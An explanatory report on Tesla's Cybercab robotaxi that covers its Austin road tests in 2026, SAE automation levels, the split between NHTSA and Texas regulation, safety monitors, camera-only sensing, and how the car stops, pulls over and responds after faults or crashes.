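# Tesla's Cybercab road tests in Austin and the rules for cars without a steering wheel or pedals

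## What the Cybercab is and who regulates it

The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat electric robotaxi, or self-driving taxi. It has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Most driverless taxis in American cities still have the controls of an ordinary car, which keeps them within federal safety standards, according to *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Most of the legal questions about the Cybercab arise because it lacks those controls.

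Tesla tested the Cybercab on roads in Austin, Texas, in the summer of 2026 and began offering paid rides there on 3 September. The next day the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces federal vehicle safety standards, announced that it was investigating whether the car meets them. Texas had already authorized Tesla to run driverless cars commercially, which does not conflict with the investigation because the state and federal governments judge different matters.

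### The unveiling in October 2024

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, presented the Cybercab on 10 October 2024 at a film studio in Burbank, California. Automotive Dive reported that it would charge by induction, with no plug port. Musk expected a price under $30,000 and production "before 2027", but added, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames" (Fortune, 2024). Domus' *Tesla unveils the Cybercab, its long-awaited robotaxi* (2024) gave 2026 as the start of production and about 20 cents a mile as the long-term operating cost.

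To make the business case, Musk told the audience that private cars stand parked for most of the day, and that a self-driving car might be used five or even ten times as much and so be five or ten times as valuable. His estimate assumes paying riders for all the extra hours, but the event offered no evidence of that demand and little evidence of how well the car drives. Wells Fargo analysts who took part compared the demonstrations to "a slow & short amusement park ride" on a well-controlled film set, according to a second report by Fortune (2024). Musk did not say where Tesla would build the car.

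Tesla roughly kept to the schedule Musk had promised. A production Cybercab was driving on Austin's streets by the end of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026). WardsAuto noted that the car was not yet on sale when the paid rides began, so the price is still only a target.

Musk also promised that, in the meantime, Tesla would offer driverless rides in its existing Model 3 and Model Y in California and Texas during 2025. Tesla's ride-hailing service, Robotaxi, began in Austin in June 2025 with modified Model Y cars. By September 2026 it had spread to five more cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026). The service used only conventional Teslas until the Cybercab joined it.

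### A blocked lane in heavy rain

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). These levels are the usual way to determine who has to act when, for example, a fallen tree blocks a self-driving car's lane in Austin in heavy rain. NHTSA uses the scheme in its own documents, and Texas wrote it into its rules.

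At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is responsible for avoiding a tree in the road. The software steers and controls the speed, but it can recognize and respond to only some of what happens on a road, so the person must watch the street the whole time and brake or steer around the tree. This is still the person's job if the software brakes first or the person is looking at a phone, because the level describes the role that the design gives a person, not how well the person fills it.

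At Level 4 the software has to deal with the tree, and everyone in the car is a passenger. If the next lane is free, the car can go around. If the software cannot work out a way past, it may contact a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who looks through the car's cameras and supplies, say, a new path; the software still does the driving along that path. And if the trip cannot go on, the software must bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. That could mean parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. It could also mean stopping in the lane. (Level 3 falls between the two: the software drives, but it may ask a person to take over and gives that person at least several seconds to do so.)

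An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the maker designed a system, such as places, types of road, weather, time of day and traffic. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. A Level 4 system has to work only inside its domain, but it must also detect when it is about to leave the domain and stop safely without help. A passing shower does not necessarily put the vehicle outside its domain. The software determines when the weather is bad enough to require a stop.

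A passenger can tell little from the label "Level 4" alone about how a car handles rain. One maker's Level 4 car may drive through a Texas thunderstorm while another's pulls over when heavy rain starts, and both would fit the definition. Removing the steering wheel does not make a car Level 5, because a Level 5 car must be able to drive wherever and whenever an ordinary human driver reasonably could.

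SAE International defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The term covers Levels 3 to 5 and excludes Level 2, where a human performs part of the task. In a Model Y, a person in the driver's seat can take the wheel if the software fails. No one on board a Cybercab has the usual controls for doing a Level 2 driver's job, so safety depends far more on whether Tesla is right that the system needs no such driver.

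Outsiders mostly cannot check a manufacturer's claim about a car's automation level. SAE International states that no complete set of tests can establish a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the finished product to do. If the Cybercab is designed as a Level 4 car, it remains Level 4 even when a Tesla employee rides along during tests, ready to intervene. But the level does not prove that the system performs well. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has long classed its cars as Level 4. In May 2026 it paused service in five cities because cars had driven into standing water, despite a software recall meant to prevent this, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026).

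The manufacturer's freedom to choose the level has one limit. A design that relies even occasionally on a remote person to take over and bring the car to safety belongs at Level 3. A remote assistant who only gives advice does not affect the level.

### Washington, Texas and Austin

American law has long divided the regulation of cars between the federal government and the states. NHTSA, a federal agency, regulates the vehicle. It sets and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the numbered rules that new vehicles must meet, and oversees recalls. States regulate the human driver and most of what happens on the road, including licences, registration, traffic law and insurance. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, proposed leaving this division largely unchanged for automated cars.

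States test people before licensing them to drive, but the Cybercab's driver is part of the vehicle, so there is no person to test. In its guidance, NHTSA urged states to let the federal government alone regulate the safety design and performance of automated driving systems, but the guidance is not binding, and Congress has passed no law on safety standards for such vehicles. The existing federal standards mostly concern equipment such as mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and NHTSA wrote many of them for a car with a driver at the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, there is no standardized method for evaluating the safety of Level 2 to Level 4 technology. NHTSA can investigate a driving system and order a recall, but only after something has gone wrong.

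Texas regulates the operation of cars without a human driver. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially in them. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization, while state and local police enforce traffic law, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The authorization covers the company, and Texas does not approve individual models. Tesla already held an authorization for its Robotaxi service, so it did not have to ask the department or notify it before adding Cybercabs to the fleet, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat*.

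Texas law poses little obstacle to a car without a steering wheel. In 2021 the state exempted vehicles that only an automated driving system can operate from state equipment rules that support a human driver and are irrelevant without one, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's page *Current Texas laws*. A state exemption cannot remove a federal requirement, however, so NHTSA still decides whether the car can go without the controls.

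Austin has very little say over how the Cybercab operates. The Texas Transportation Code's *Exclusive Regulation of the Operation of Automated Motor Vehicles* (2023) provides that a city "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of such cars. Austin therefore could not have capped the number of Cybercabs, kept them off a particular street or delayed the launch. The city can still prepare for the cars and keep records. City officials discussed the Cybercab with Tesla starting with its debut in 2024, and Tesla trained Austin's first responders before the launch. City staff also compile a public log of incidents reported by other departments and by residents who call in, and they pass safety concerns on to the companies. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* states that the city does not validate these reports. Austin's police can enforce the same traffic laws that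 apply to everyone else.

### Two declarations that people confuse

Tesla has made one declaration under federal law and another to Texas. Both rely on the company's own assurance, and news reports call both "self-certification", so they are easy to confuse.

Under federal self-certification, the manufacturer declares, on a label permanently fixed to the vehicle, that the vehicle meets every applicable federal safety standard. No agency approves the design beforehand, but NHTSA may check it afterwards.

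The declaration still has legal force. The U.S. Code prohibits people from issuing the certificate if, using reasonable care, they have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect. A neighbouring section, *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment*, bars companies, with some exceptions, from selling a new vehicle or putting it into interstate commerce unless it meets the standards and carries the certification. Most certifications are never investigated. Condon explains that regulators look into those they suspect of breaking the rules.

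Texas defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or Level 5 operation. A company that applies for state authorization acknowledges in writing, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. When the authorization requirement took effect in May 2026, Tesla had 42 cars on the state's list as Level 4. Tesla had told regulators that most of its cars had Level 2 systems, and The Next Web reported that the company had not disclosed how it determined that the 42 cars were Level 4.

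Neither declaration establishes what the other claims. An ordinary Model Y that a customer drives with Tesla's Level 2 software is federally certified, but Tesla does not claim that it is Level 4. If the same car ran software that Tesla classes as Level 4, it would still have its brake pedal and mirrors, so any federal standard that calls for them would raise no new problem. If the Cybercab's software handled the rain and the fallen tree perfectly every time, that would be excellent evidence for the Texas statement, but it would leave open whether a car without a brake pedal complies with a federal standard that assumes one.

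Whether the Cybercab complies depends largely on which federal safety standards apply to it. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla maintains that the car already complies and needs no exemption, the special federal permission that would cap production. A company could reach that conclusion by showing that the car meets each requirement, or by deciding that some requirements do not apply to a car that no human drives. NHTSA has said its investigation will examine whether Tesla took the second approach. The agency is rewriting several of these standards, but the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

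The two declarations overlap on federal compliance. A company acknowledges to Texas, among other things, that its vehicle has an automated driving system "in compliance with applicable federal law", and Axios describes companies as attesting that their vehicles comply with federal safety standards. A federal finding against the Cybercab would therefore cast doubt on part of what Tesla told the state. It would probably not end the Texas authorization by itself, because TxDMV reserves enforcement for cars whose operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury or death. A missing pedal might violate federal rules without meeting that test.

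## The Austin road tests of summer 2026

Tesla announced on X that "engineering tests of the first production Cybercab have begun in Austin", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla begins ‘engineering tests’ of first production Cybercab in Austin*. The post included a 26-second video shot inside the car. It shows the Cybercab driving through city traffic in daylight, turning and changing lanes, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Tesla Cybercab autonomous test video hints at trademark obsession with cabin safety*. A Tesla employee, whom the company calls a safety monitor, sits in the right-hand seat, and nobody sits on the left, where an American car would have its steering wheel.

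### The date

News reports differ on the day of the announcement. Electrek placed the post "early Monday", which would be 29 June, while Alvarez wrote that Tesla posted the video on Tuesday 30 June. Some coverage is dated 1 July, including Curry (2026), *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*.

Tesla's own posts support Tuesday. Its X account published the video on 30 June, US time, and its account on the Chinese social network Weibo followed on 1 July, according to 新华报业网's *特斯拉首台量产Cybercab开启工程测试 驾驶位无人乘坐* (2026). *无方向盘、无踏板，特斯拉Cybercab量产版启动公开道路工程测试* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the footage and is time-stamped 2:50 p.m. on 30 June in Beijing, which was 1:50 a.m. in Austin. Tesla therefore probably posted the video shortly after midnight in Austin, when it was still Monday evening in California. That may be why some people remember a Monday.

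Tesla started driving before the post. It must have filmed its daylight drive on Monday 29 June or earlier, because the Chinese report appeared before sunrise in Austin on Tuesday. In its second-quarter shareholder update, Tesla wrote only that test drives of production Cybercabs on public roads began "during the quarter", which ended on 30 June (Juurikas, 2026, *Tesla Q2 2026 earnings deck recap*).

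### Earlier Cybercabs, with and without a wheel

By then Tesla had been driving Cybercabs for about twenty months. In November 2024, a few weeks after the unveiling, it ran them along the main building of Gigafactory Texas, its plant in Austin. Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, reported that employees used a modified gaming joystick when they needed to intervene. It relied on Joe Tegtmeyer, a drone pilot who regularly films the plant. The first known drive on a public road was in October 2025, with a safety driver, near Tesla's engineering offices in Los Altos, California, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab ramps Robotaxi public street testing as vehicle enters mass production*.

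In late December 2025, people in Austin photographed Cybercabs with a steering wheel, side mirrors and a human driver. Gear Crushers' *Production Tesla Cybercab Hits Public Roads Again* collected several of the pictures. According to Teslarati, Tesla temporarily added the steering wheels and pedals to satisfy current safety rules while the cars gathered data on the road.

On 19 December, Notebookcheck's *Tesla takes car without steering wheel on public roads* described a Cybercab with no wheel or pedals driving around downtown Austin, but the evidence is thin. Notebookcheck did not know whether anyone was inside and reasoned that a Tesla engineer must have been, which suggests that it had no clear view of the cabin. The pictures from the following week show a wheel, so the earlier car probably had one too.

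According to Gear Crushers, the first production Cybercab came off the line on 17 February 2026, and Musk congratulated the team on X that day. Tesla North's *First Production Tesla Cybercabs at Giga Texas Lack Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that Tegtmeyer's drone footage three days later showed several cars, apparently without steering wheels, at the plant's crash-test site.

In March Tesla was still loading Cybercabs with steering wheels onto trailers for testing in other cities, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla sends Cybercab robotaxis from Giga Texas to testing locations*. In mid-April roughly 50 Cybercabs stood around the factory, and Teslarati reported that most of those in view still had steering wheels and pedals. So for at least two months after production began, a Cybercab on the road could have had both.

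In April, Tesla released its first official film of a finished Cybercab driving itself. The car, which had no steering wheel or pedals, went from the production line to an outdoor staging area, according to Tesla North's *First Video of Tesla Cybercab Navigating Giga Texas Production Line* (2026). The same week, Musk posted a clip of a driverless Cybercab leaving the factory floor and driving onto streets, and another that seemed to show several in formation on a road, according to Newswav's *Tesla starts production of Cybercab robotaxi*. On 28 May, he shared a video of Cybercabs driving themselves off the factory's property.

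Tegtmeyer filmed ten Cybercabs driving in a pack on the plant's test track on 22 June, and by 27 June footage of an empty car without a steering wheel was circulating. Both sightings come from BASENOR's *Tesla Cybercab Spotted Simulating Pickups and Drop-offs* (2026), a compilation of X posts by a company that sells Tesla accessories. BASENOR also listed places in San Francisco and Dallas where Cybercabs had rehearsed picking up and dropping off passengers.

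### What was new

The Next Web called the Austin drives the first time Tesla had put a vehicle without manual controls on public roads. That may be right, but the spring videos leave some doubt. If the cars that left the factory's property in May had no steering wheels, Tesla had driven such cars on at least a short stretch of public road a month earlier. The April footage is inconclusive because a road inside the plant's grounds can look like a street in a short clip.

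In its June announcement, Tesla said for the first time that it was testing a production Cybercab in ordinary city traffic with no one on board able to take over the driving. Before that, Cybercabs with a steering wheel and a human driver had driven in Austin, Cybercabs without a wheel had driven themselves at the factory, and Tesla's Model Ys had carried passengers around Austin with nobody in the driver's seat.

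Curry suggested that Tesla may have started the tests because of a federal proposal, made the previous week, to stop requiring brake pedals in cars that only software drives. The existing rules still applied to the tests.

### What engineering tests can establish

Tesla's post did not define "engineering tests". IT之家 took the phrase to mean that Tesla was checking the reliability of production hardware in real traffic, with no rides for the public. Tesla had already learned a good deal from prototypes, which mainly test the design. Testing a car from the assembly line can also reveal faults in how the factory builds it, such as a slightly crooked camera.

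A crooked camera matters a great deal in a Tesla because the car relies on cameras alone, without the laser and radar sensors that Waymo adds. To locate a pedestrian, the software needs the exact direction each camera points. If a camera is one degree off from the direction set in the software, a pedestrian 150 feet ahead will appear more than two and a half feet to one side of their true position, which could make someone on the kerb appear to be in the lane. Engineers correct such errors by calibration, and driving on real streets can show whether the calibration holds after potholes, heat and a few weeks of use.

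The driving software was less novel. On Tesla's second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president for AI, told investors that the Cybercab would use the same models as the Model Y, from a version called V15. The Robotaxi fleet was already running early builds of V15, with about 40% of the planned improvements merged. Tesla could therefore use its Model Ys to learn much of what the software could do in Austin's traffic.

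The Model Ys could not show how that software would handle a different car. The Cybercab weighs 3,113 pounds and is the first Tesla with front-wheel drive, Alvarez notes. It will not respond to the same braking or steering command in quite the same way as a Model Y, and a small error in the response matters more when the car is passing close to a parked lorry than when it is cruising along an empty road.

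Tesla evidently thought this work was unfinished. According to Dolphin Research's summary of the July call, the company was gathering driving data with Cybercabs fitted with a steering wheel and pedals before substantially expanding the fleet, because the chassis is new. Musk said Tesla needed more time to test the chassis, PBS reported. The cars with steering wheels were thus still useful three weeks after the announcement. A human can drive one through a manoeuvre before the software is ready to try it, or take over when the software gets it wrong.

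Some tests are easier to do on a track, where engineers can repeat the same manoeuvre on the same surface. On 8 July Tegtmeyer filmed workers laying rough cobblestones on the factory's test track, according to BASENOR's *Cybercab Testing Ramps Up as Giga Texas Track Gets NVH Upgrades* (2026). Carmakers use such surfaces to find rattles and vibrations that don't show up on smooth asphalt. Alvarez pointed out the Cybercab's thick windshield pillars, which can be stronger than usual because no driver has to see around them, and suggested that they would probably protect passengers better in a crash. Confirming that requires laboratory tests, because driving around Austin would test it only in a serious crash.

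### What a 26-second video leaves out

The video doesn't show how many trips the car could complete safely, how far it could go without an intervention or which situations gave it the most trouble. Teslarati's *Tesla sends production Cybercab with no steering wheel, pedals to on-road testing* lists these as questions Tesla needed the early rides to answer before the public could ride.

At 30 miles an hour, a car would cover a little more than a fifth of a mile during Tesla's 26-second clip. Electrek's *Tesla claims Cybercab driving employees at Giga Texas* (2026) put the crash rate of Tesla's supervised Austin fleet at about one per 57,000 miles and described it as roughly four times worse than that of human drivers. At that rate, a car would drive the length of the clip more than 260,000 times, on average, between crashes. Even a poor system would therefore be expected to produce a clean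 clip, and Tesla chose which 26 seconds to publish.

The number of cars is also uncertain. The phrase "the first production Cybercab" in the post could mean a single car or the production model in general, while Tesla used the plural in its shareholder update. Curry noted that the company had not said how many Cybercabs would drive in Austin over the following weeks. IT之家 reported 34 cars in the city centre but attributed the figure only to unnamed "research", so it deserves little weight.

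The sentence in the shareholder update about the Cybercab's road tests gives no mileage or count of interventions, so outsiders could not judge from it how well the tests were going. Tesla did publish mileage for its Robotaxi service, which did not yet use Cybercabs. It reported about 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June, and Elluswamy told investors that the service's cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision.

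### The monitor's seat

When Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in June 2025, it had about ten Model Ys in South Austin, charged a flat $4.20 a ride and put an employee in the passenger seat of each car as a safety monitor, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. In September, Electrek reported, Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat. They had more control over the car there because the wheel and brake pedal were in front of them.

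In January 2026 Tesla began to remove the monitors from some rides. IT之家 dated the change to 22 January, but Elluswamy placed the first fully unsupervised cars "around the end of last year". His summary of the programme for investors made progress sound steadier than it was, because it went from monitors in the passenger seat to cars without monitors and left out the months when monitors sat in the driver's seat.

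Electrek cited reports that vehicles carrying safety monitors followed some of the cars that had nobody in the front seats. It concluded that Tesla had moved the monitors to other cars instead of doing without them.

Accounts of how far the removal had gone by the summer seem to conflict. IT之家 wrote that service without monitors covered the whole city by 3 June, while Electrek counted only "a handful" of cars without supervisors in all of Texas. Both can be correct, because a few cars can serve a large area. The number of cars is a better measure of how much Tesla trusted its software, because a company can enlarge its service area without removing employees from its cars.

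The monitor in the June video sits where the first Robotaxi monitors sat a year earlier, but has fewer ways to intervene. *More On Robotaxis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, describing the monitors in the Model Y fleet as people who could hit "the kill switch". If a Model Y's software can't continue, the monitor can also move to the driver's seat and drive the car away. The Cybercab has an emergency-stop button, but nobody on board can steer it.

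If the car swings around a fallen tree and heads towards an oncoming van, a monitor at the wheel of a Model Y could steer back or accelerate through the gap, but a monitor in a Cybercab could only try to stop the car, which might leave it in the van's path. Stopping is often the right response on a city street, but not always, and a monitor with no other option may hesitate to do it.

This makes any future intervention counts for the two cars hard to compare. A person at a steering wheel can correct a slight drift in a second, and Tesla can record the correction. A monitor who can only stop the car would probably let the same drift pass. The Cybercab might then show fewer interventions than the Model Y while driving no better.

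Much of the monitor's work in a Cybercab is therefore observation. The employee can notice hard braking or hesitation at a junction and tell the engineers how the ride felt. IT之家 called the monitors standard practice at this stage and wrote that their presence did not mean the car needed human intervention. That is fair, but Tesla still wanted someone aboard who could respond to an emergency.

Tesla also has a commercial reason to remove the monitor. The Cybercab has only two seats and the monitor takes one, so a couple could not ride together. In a five-seat Model Y, a family can still ride in the back with an employee in front.

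### Rides for employees

On 10 July Tesla's Robotaxi account posted a clip of a gold Cybercab driving itself across a parking lot at Gigafactory Texas. The main Tesla account added, "Cybercab employee rides at Giga Texas starting soon." Tesla gave no route or fleet size, and Electrek could not tell whether employees would get a shuttle across the site or only a lap of the parking lot.

Popa (2026) pointed out in *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story* that several outlets had reported that the rides had already started. One was BASENOR's *Tesla Cybercab Hits Milestone* (2026), which later added that Tegtmeyer had seen the shuttle running by 13 July. Tesla confirmed in its shareholder update that it began offering the rides on the factory campus that month. These accounts are all consistent with a start between 10 and 13 July.

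The shuttle let Tesla test parts of a taxi service that the road tests with a monitor may not have covered, such as whether passengers who had not worked on the car could use it without help. The driving was also easier than in central Austin because the rides stayed on Tesla's own site.

In August The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Tesla planned to offer employees rides on Austin's public roads and to add Cybercabs to the Robotaxi service a few days later. The Next Web covered the report in *Tesla’s Cybercab is finally launching*. A video that circulated late that month showed a Cybercab driving in Austin at night with no monitor on board, according to BASENOR's *Tesla Cybercab Spotted Driving Unsupervised at Night in Austin*, which cautioned that more sightings were needed to confirm this. Paid rides began on 3 September, a little over nine weeks after Tesla announced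 the tests.

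## How a car without a steering wheel or pedals is driven, stopped and moved

To start a Cybercab trip, the passenger enters a destination in the Robotaxi app. The car drives up, detects the passenger's phone and opens a door. Once everyone has buckled up and the doors and trunk are shut, the passenger touches "Start Ride" on the center screen, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). During the trip the passenger can change the destination or ask the car to pull over, but software does all the steering and braking.

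### From the cameras to the wheels

The Cybercab has cameras around its body, including on the front fenders and the pillars behind the doors. Microphones on the same pillars pick up sirens and voices outside, according to The Autopian's *The First Responder’s Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*, an article about Tesla's instructions for emergency crews.

Most digital cameras turn sensor readings into a picture that looks right to people, which can lose detail in deep shadow or bright glare. BASENOR's *Tesla Drops Cybercab Tutorial Video as Austin Rides Go Live* (2026) credits a Tesla engineer with a "raw photon count" method that gives the driving software more of the original information.

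Many times a second, the software has to find the road, the other vehicles and the people in those images, predict where they are going, and choose a path and a speed. Tesla calls the software Full Self-Driving, the name it also uses for the Level 2 system in its customers' cars. Teslarati noted in an early article on the Cybercab that those cars have collected training data from human drivers for years.

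In most cars, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. The Cybercabs that Tesla fitted with a steering wheel for testing have no such shaft. They use steer-by-wire, in which the steering wheel sends an electrical signal and a motor turns the front wheels, and their pedals are electronic too, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026). In a Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals, the computer presumably sends the same kinds of signal itself. To slow the car, it can apply the ordinary brakes or use the drive motor as a generator, which also recharges the battery.

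### Weight, battery and range

In June 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its certification documents for the car, which list a weight of 3,113 pounds, a 219-horsepower motor and a battery of 47.6 kilowatt-hours, usually rounded to 48. At that weight, it was the lightest electric car on the American market, according to Hogan's *Full Tesla Cybercab Specs*. Leaving out the back seat helped reduce the weight, and a Tesla engineer said the Cybercab has roughly half as many parts as a Model 3, Teslarati reported. The EPA certificate covers emissions rules and does not assess how safely the car drives, according to EVwire.

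Published range figures run from 262 to 418 miles, but they all come from the same tests. The highest, reported in Motor1's *Tesla Cybercab Finally Reveals Key Specs*, is the raw laboratory result for mixed city and highway driving. The EPA usually multiplies such results by about 0.7 to allow for real conditions, according to *Tesla Cybercab's full specs are now out* (Vlad, 2026). This lowers the mixed-driving result from 418 miles to about 292, and the highway-only result from 375 to about 262.

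Tesla's efficiency figure supports the lower range estimate for mixed driving, so it is reasonable to expect about 290 miles. Lars Moravy, the company's vice-president of vehicle engineering, has said that the car uses 165 watt-hours per mile. At that rate a full battery would last about 288 miles. To travel 418 miles, the car would have to use only 114 watt-hours per mile.

The figure of 165 watt-hours per mile appears to leave out energy lost in charging. According to Electrek (2026), a full charge takes 53.4 kilowatt-hours from the wall, about 12% more than the battery holds, or roughly 180 watt-hours per mile. Wireless charging, still the car's main method, generally loses more. Tesla presented the car in 2024 as having no charging socket but has since added one, which its emergency guide shows on the rear bumper.

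### Backups for power, steering and brakes

A car without a human driver needs some way to keep steering and braking when a part fails. If the power steering in a Model Y stops working, a person in the driver's seat can still turn the front wheels with some effort, but a Cybercab passenger has no steering wheel to turn.

Tesla has disclosed one backup for electrical power. The car has a large 400-volt battery for the motor and a small 48-volt battery under the hood for equipment such as the airbags, door locks, lights and touchscreen. The large battery charges the small one and can also power the 48-volt system directly, so Tesla warns rescuers that cutting the small battery's cable may not switch that system off.

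The guide does not describe a second steering motor, a second braking system or a spare driving computer, and it does not identify the main computer. The car may have all of these backups. Tesla had little reason to cover such details in a guide for rescuers, who mostly need to know what could shock, burn or crush them. But an outsider cannot tell from the guide whether the Cybercab could still steer to the kerb if its steering motor failed.

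### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla relies on cameras to see the road, while Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also use radar and lidar, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026). Lidar measures the distance to objects by timing how long laser pulses take to bounce back. Radar does something similar with radio waves.

One argument for using only cameras is that they are cheap, which matters because Tesla wants to build a very large number of cars. Cameras are also the one sensor that no self-driving car can do without, because neither lidar nor radar can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. People drive by sight, so images evidently contain most of the information a driver needs. Adding other sensors can also produce conflicting data. If radar detects an obstacle where the cameras show an empty road, perhaps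 because of a metal bridge overhead, the software has to select which sensor's data to use, and a wrong choice could make the car brake hard for no reason.

Supporters of lidar and radar answer that the sensors fail in different conditions. Low sun can wash out a camera image without affecting radar, which also works through fog. Lidar works in complete darkness. Software that has only images must estimate distance from them, and an unusual object, such as a trailer the colour of the sky, can cause a serious mistake. A lidar or radar reading might reveal the error. Supporters therefore consider disagreement between sensors useful, because it gives the car a reason to slow down.

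People also crash in fog, so comparing cameras with human eyesight doesn't settle the argument for either side. A Level 4 car can in principle make up for weaker sensors by stopping sooner when visibility drops, so a camera-only taxi might be safe but unavailable on more days. This works better for fog, which usually thickens over minutes, than for sudden glare at the end of an underpass. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 117 feet in two seconds of glare.

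The evidence from the road is mixed. NHTSA is investigating the role of Tesla's supervised software in several crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Those cars were Level 2, and their human drivers should also have been watching, so the crashes are not direct evidence of how the Cybercab performs. Waymo's cars have additional sensors but have still driven into standing water.

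### A passenger who wants to stop

A passenger can make the car pull over by touching "Pull Over" on the screen, using the app, or pressing a Stop button on the ceiling between the lights. The car then has to find a safe place at the side of the road, which may take a while on a highway. The Stop button, which Tesla reserves for emergencies, also ends the ride and connects the passenger to Tesla's support staff.

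In immediate danger, a rider can pull the door lever all the way up, which releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed, the car may pull over instead. A light pull does nothing during a ride, which reduces the risk of an accidental stop. Tesla warns that misusing the lever could cause a crash.

The safety monitor in the June road tests may have had controls that passengers don't have. Hogan, in *Tesla Starts Testing Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab On Austin Streets*, wrote at the time that it was unknown whether or how the monitor could control the car. If the monitor had only the controls passengers now have, pressing the Stop button would have made the car look for a place to park, and the monitor could have stopped it immediately only by opening a door in traffic.

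### A scene the software cannot handle

Under Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for the Model Y fleet, a fire crew that has closed a street can ask the company to keep its robotaxis out of the area within 1,000 feet. The restriction lasts about an hour unless the crew asks for longer. In the Cybercab's own plan, which The Autopian quotes, Tesla says it designed the car to follow clear hand signals from emergency workers and paths marked by cones.

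Under its Model Y plan, Tesla allows the cars to drive in light and moderate rain, fog and snow, but not in heavy rain or floods. If a storm starts during a trip, the car should pull over at the nearest safe place, and staff can then recover the car or pick up the passengers. The Cybercab uses the same driving software, so its limits are probably similar.

If the car is stuck for another reason, a Tesla employee may be able to help remotely, either by advising the software or by driving the car. An employee who only gives advice, such as a route around a badly parked van, leaves the driving to the software, which can still brake if a child runs out. In remote driving, the employee controls the steering and speed over the network but sees everything after a slight delay. If the delay is half a second, a car at 30 miles an hour travels 22 feet before the employee's response to a hazard reaches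 it. Remote driving is therefore much easier to justify at walking pace than at normal traffic speeds.

Tesla's documents do not make clear whether its staff steer a car remotely or give it a path to follow. Under the Model Y plan, a representative can "remotely" move a car that is stopped in a dangerous position. Under the Cybercab plan, as quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, emergency workers can ask a representative for "guidance or assistance" with moving the car. Teslarati's early article described remote driving as a backup that Tesla might need at first.

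Both kinds of help need a connection. If a Cybercab has connection trouble, it flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over on its own at the nearest safe place. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026), Tesla has said it will soon fit the cars with Starlink satellite equipment, which could help where the mobile network is weak.

### Blinded cameras

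Mud on one camera may matter little if neighbouring cameras cover most of the same view, but fog, spray or low sun can affect several cameras at once.

Passengers cannot turn the climate control off completely, because the car may need the airflow to "help maintain visibility", presumably by keeping the windshield from misting in front of a camera. The car also carries a tank of compressed air, with hoses running through the body. Tesla does not state the tank's purpose in its emergency guide, but an obvious use would be to blow dirt and water off the cameras.

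After a hardware fault, the Cybercab should flash its lights and try to pull over, as it should when it loses its connection. That instruction does not specify how many cameras the car can lose before it stops, or how it finds the kerb if it has lost most of them. Remote staff could give only limited help because they would rely on the same failed cameras. A passenger may have a clear view through the windshield, but can only ask the car to stop.

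### Loss of power

If the 48-volt battery fails, the large battery may keep the equipment running. If the 48-volt system loses all power, the touchscreen turns off, and people inside can't use it to open a door or call for help. To open a door, a passenger must then lift the door lever fully and push the door outwards and upwards. Without power, the door is heavy and won't stay open, and a closed window may shatter.

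The parking brake comes on when the 48-volt supply runs low. Tesla mentions this in its instructions for pushing a stopped car, but does not describe what would happen if the supply failed while the car was moving at 40 miles an hour.

Emergency workers can't roll the stopped car away without 48-volt power, which is needed to release it for pushing. They also can't open the hood from inside. They have to connect an external 48-volt supply, because an ordinary 12-volt jump starter won't work. Tesla advises against restoring power after a crash because of the risk of fire.

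### After a crash

When the Cybercab detects a crash, it should stop, park and switch off self-driving "where possible". It then flashes its hazard lights at about twice the normal speed, unlocks the doors and opens a voice link to Tesla's support staff, who can call 911. If the airbags inflate, the car also lowers the windows and disconnects the large battery from the rest of the high-voltage system.

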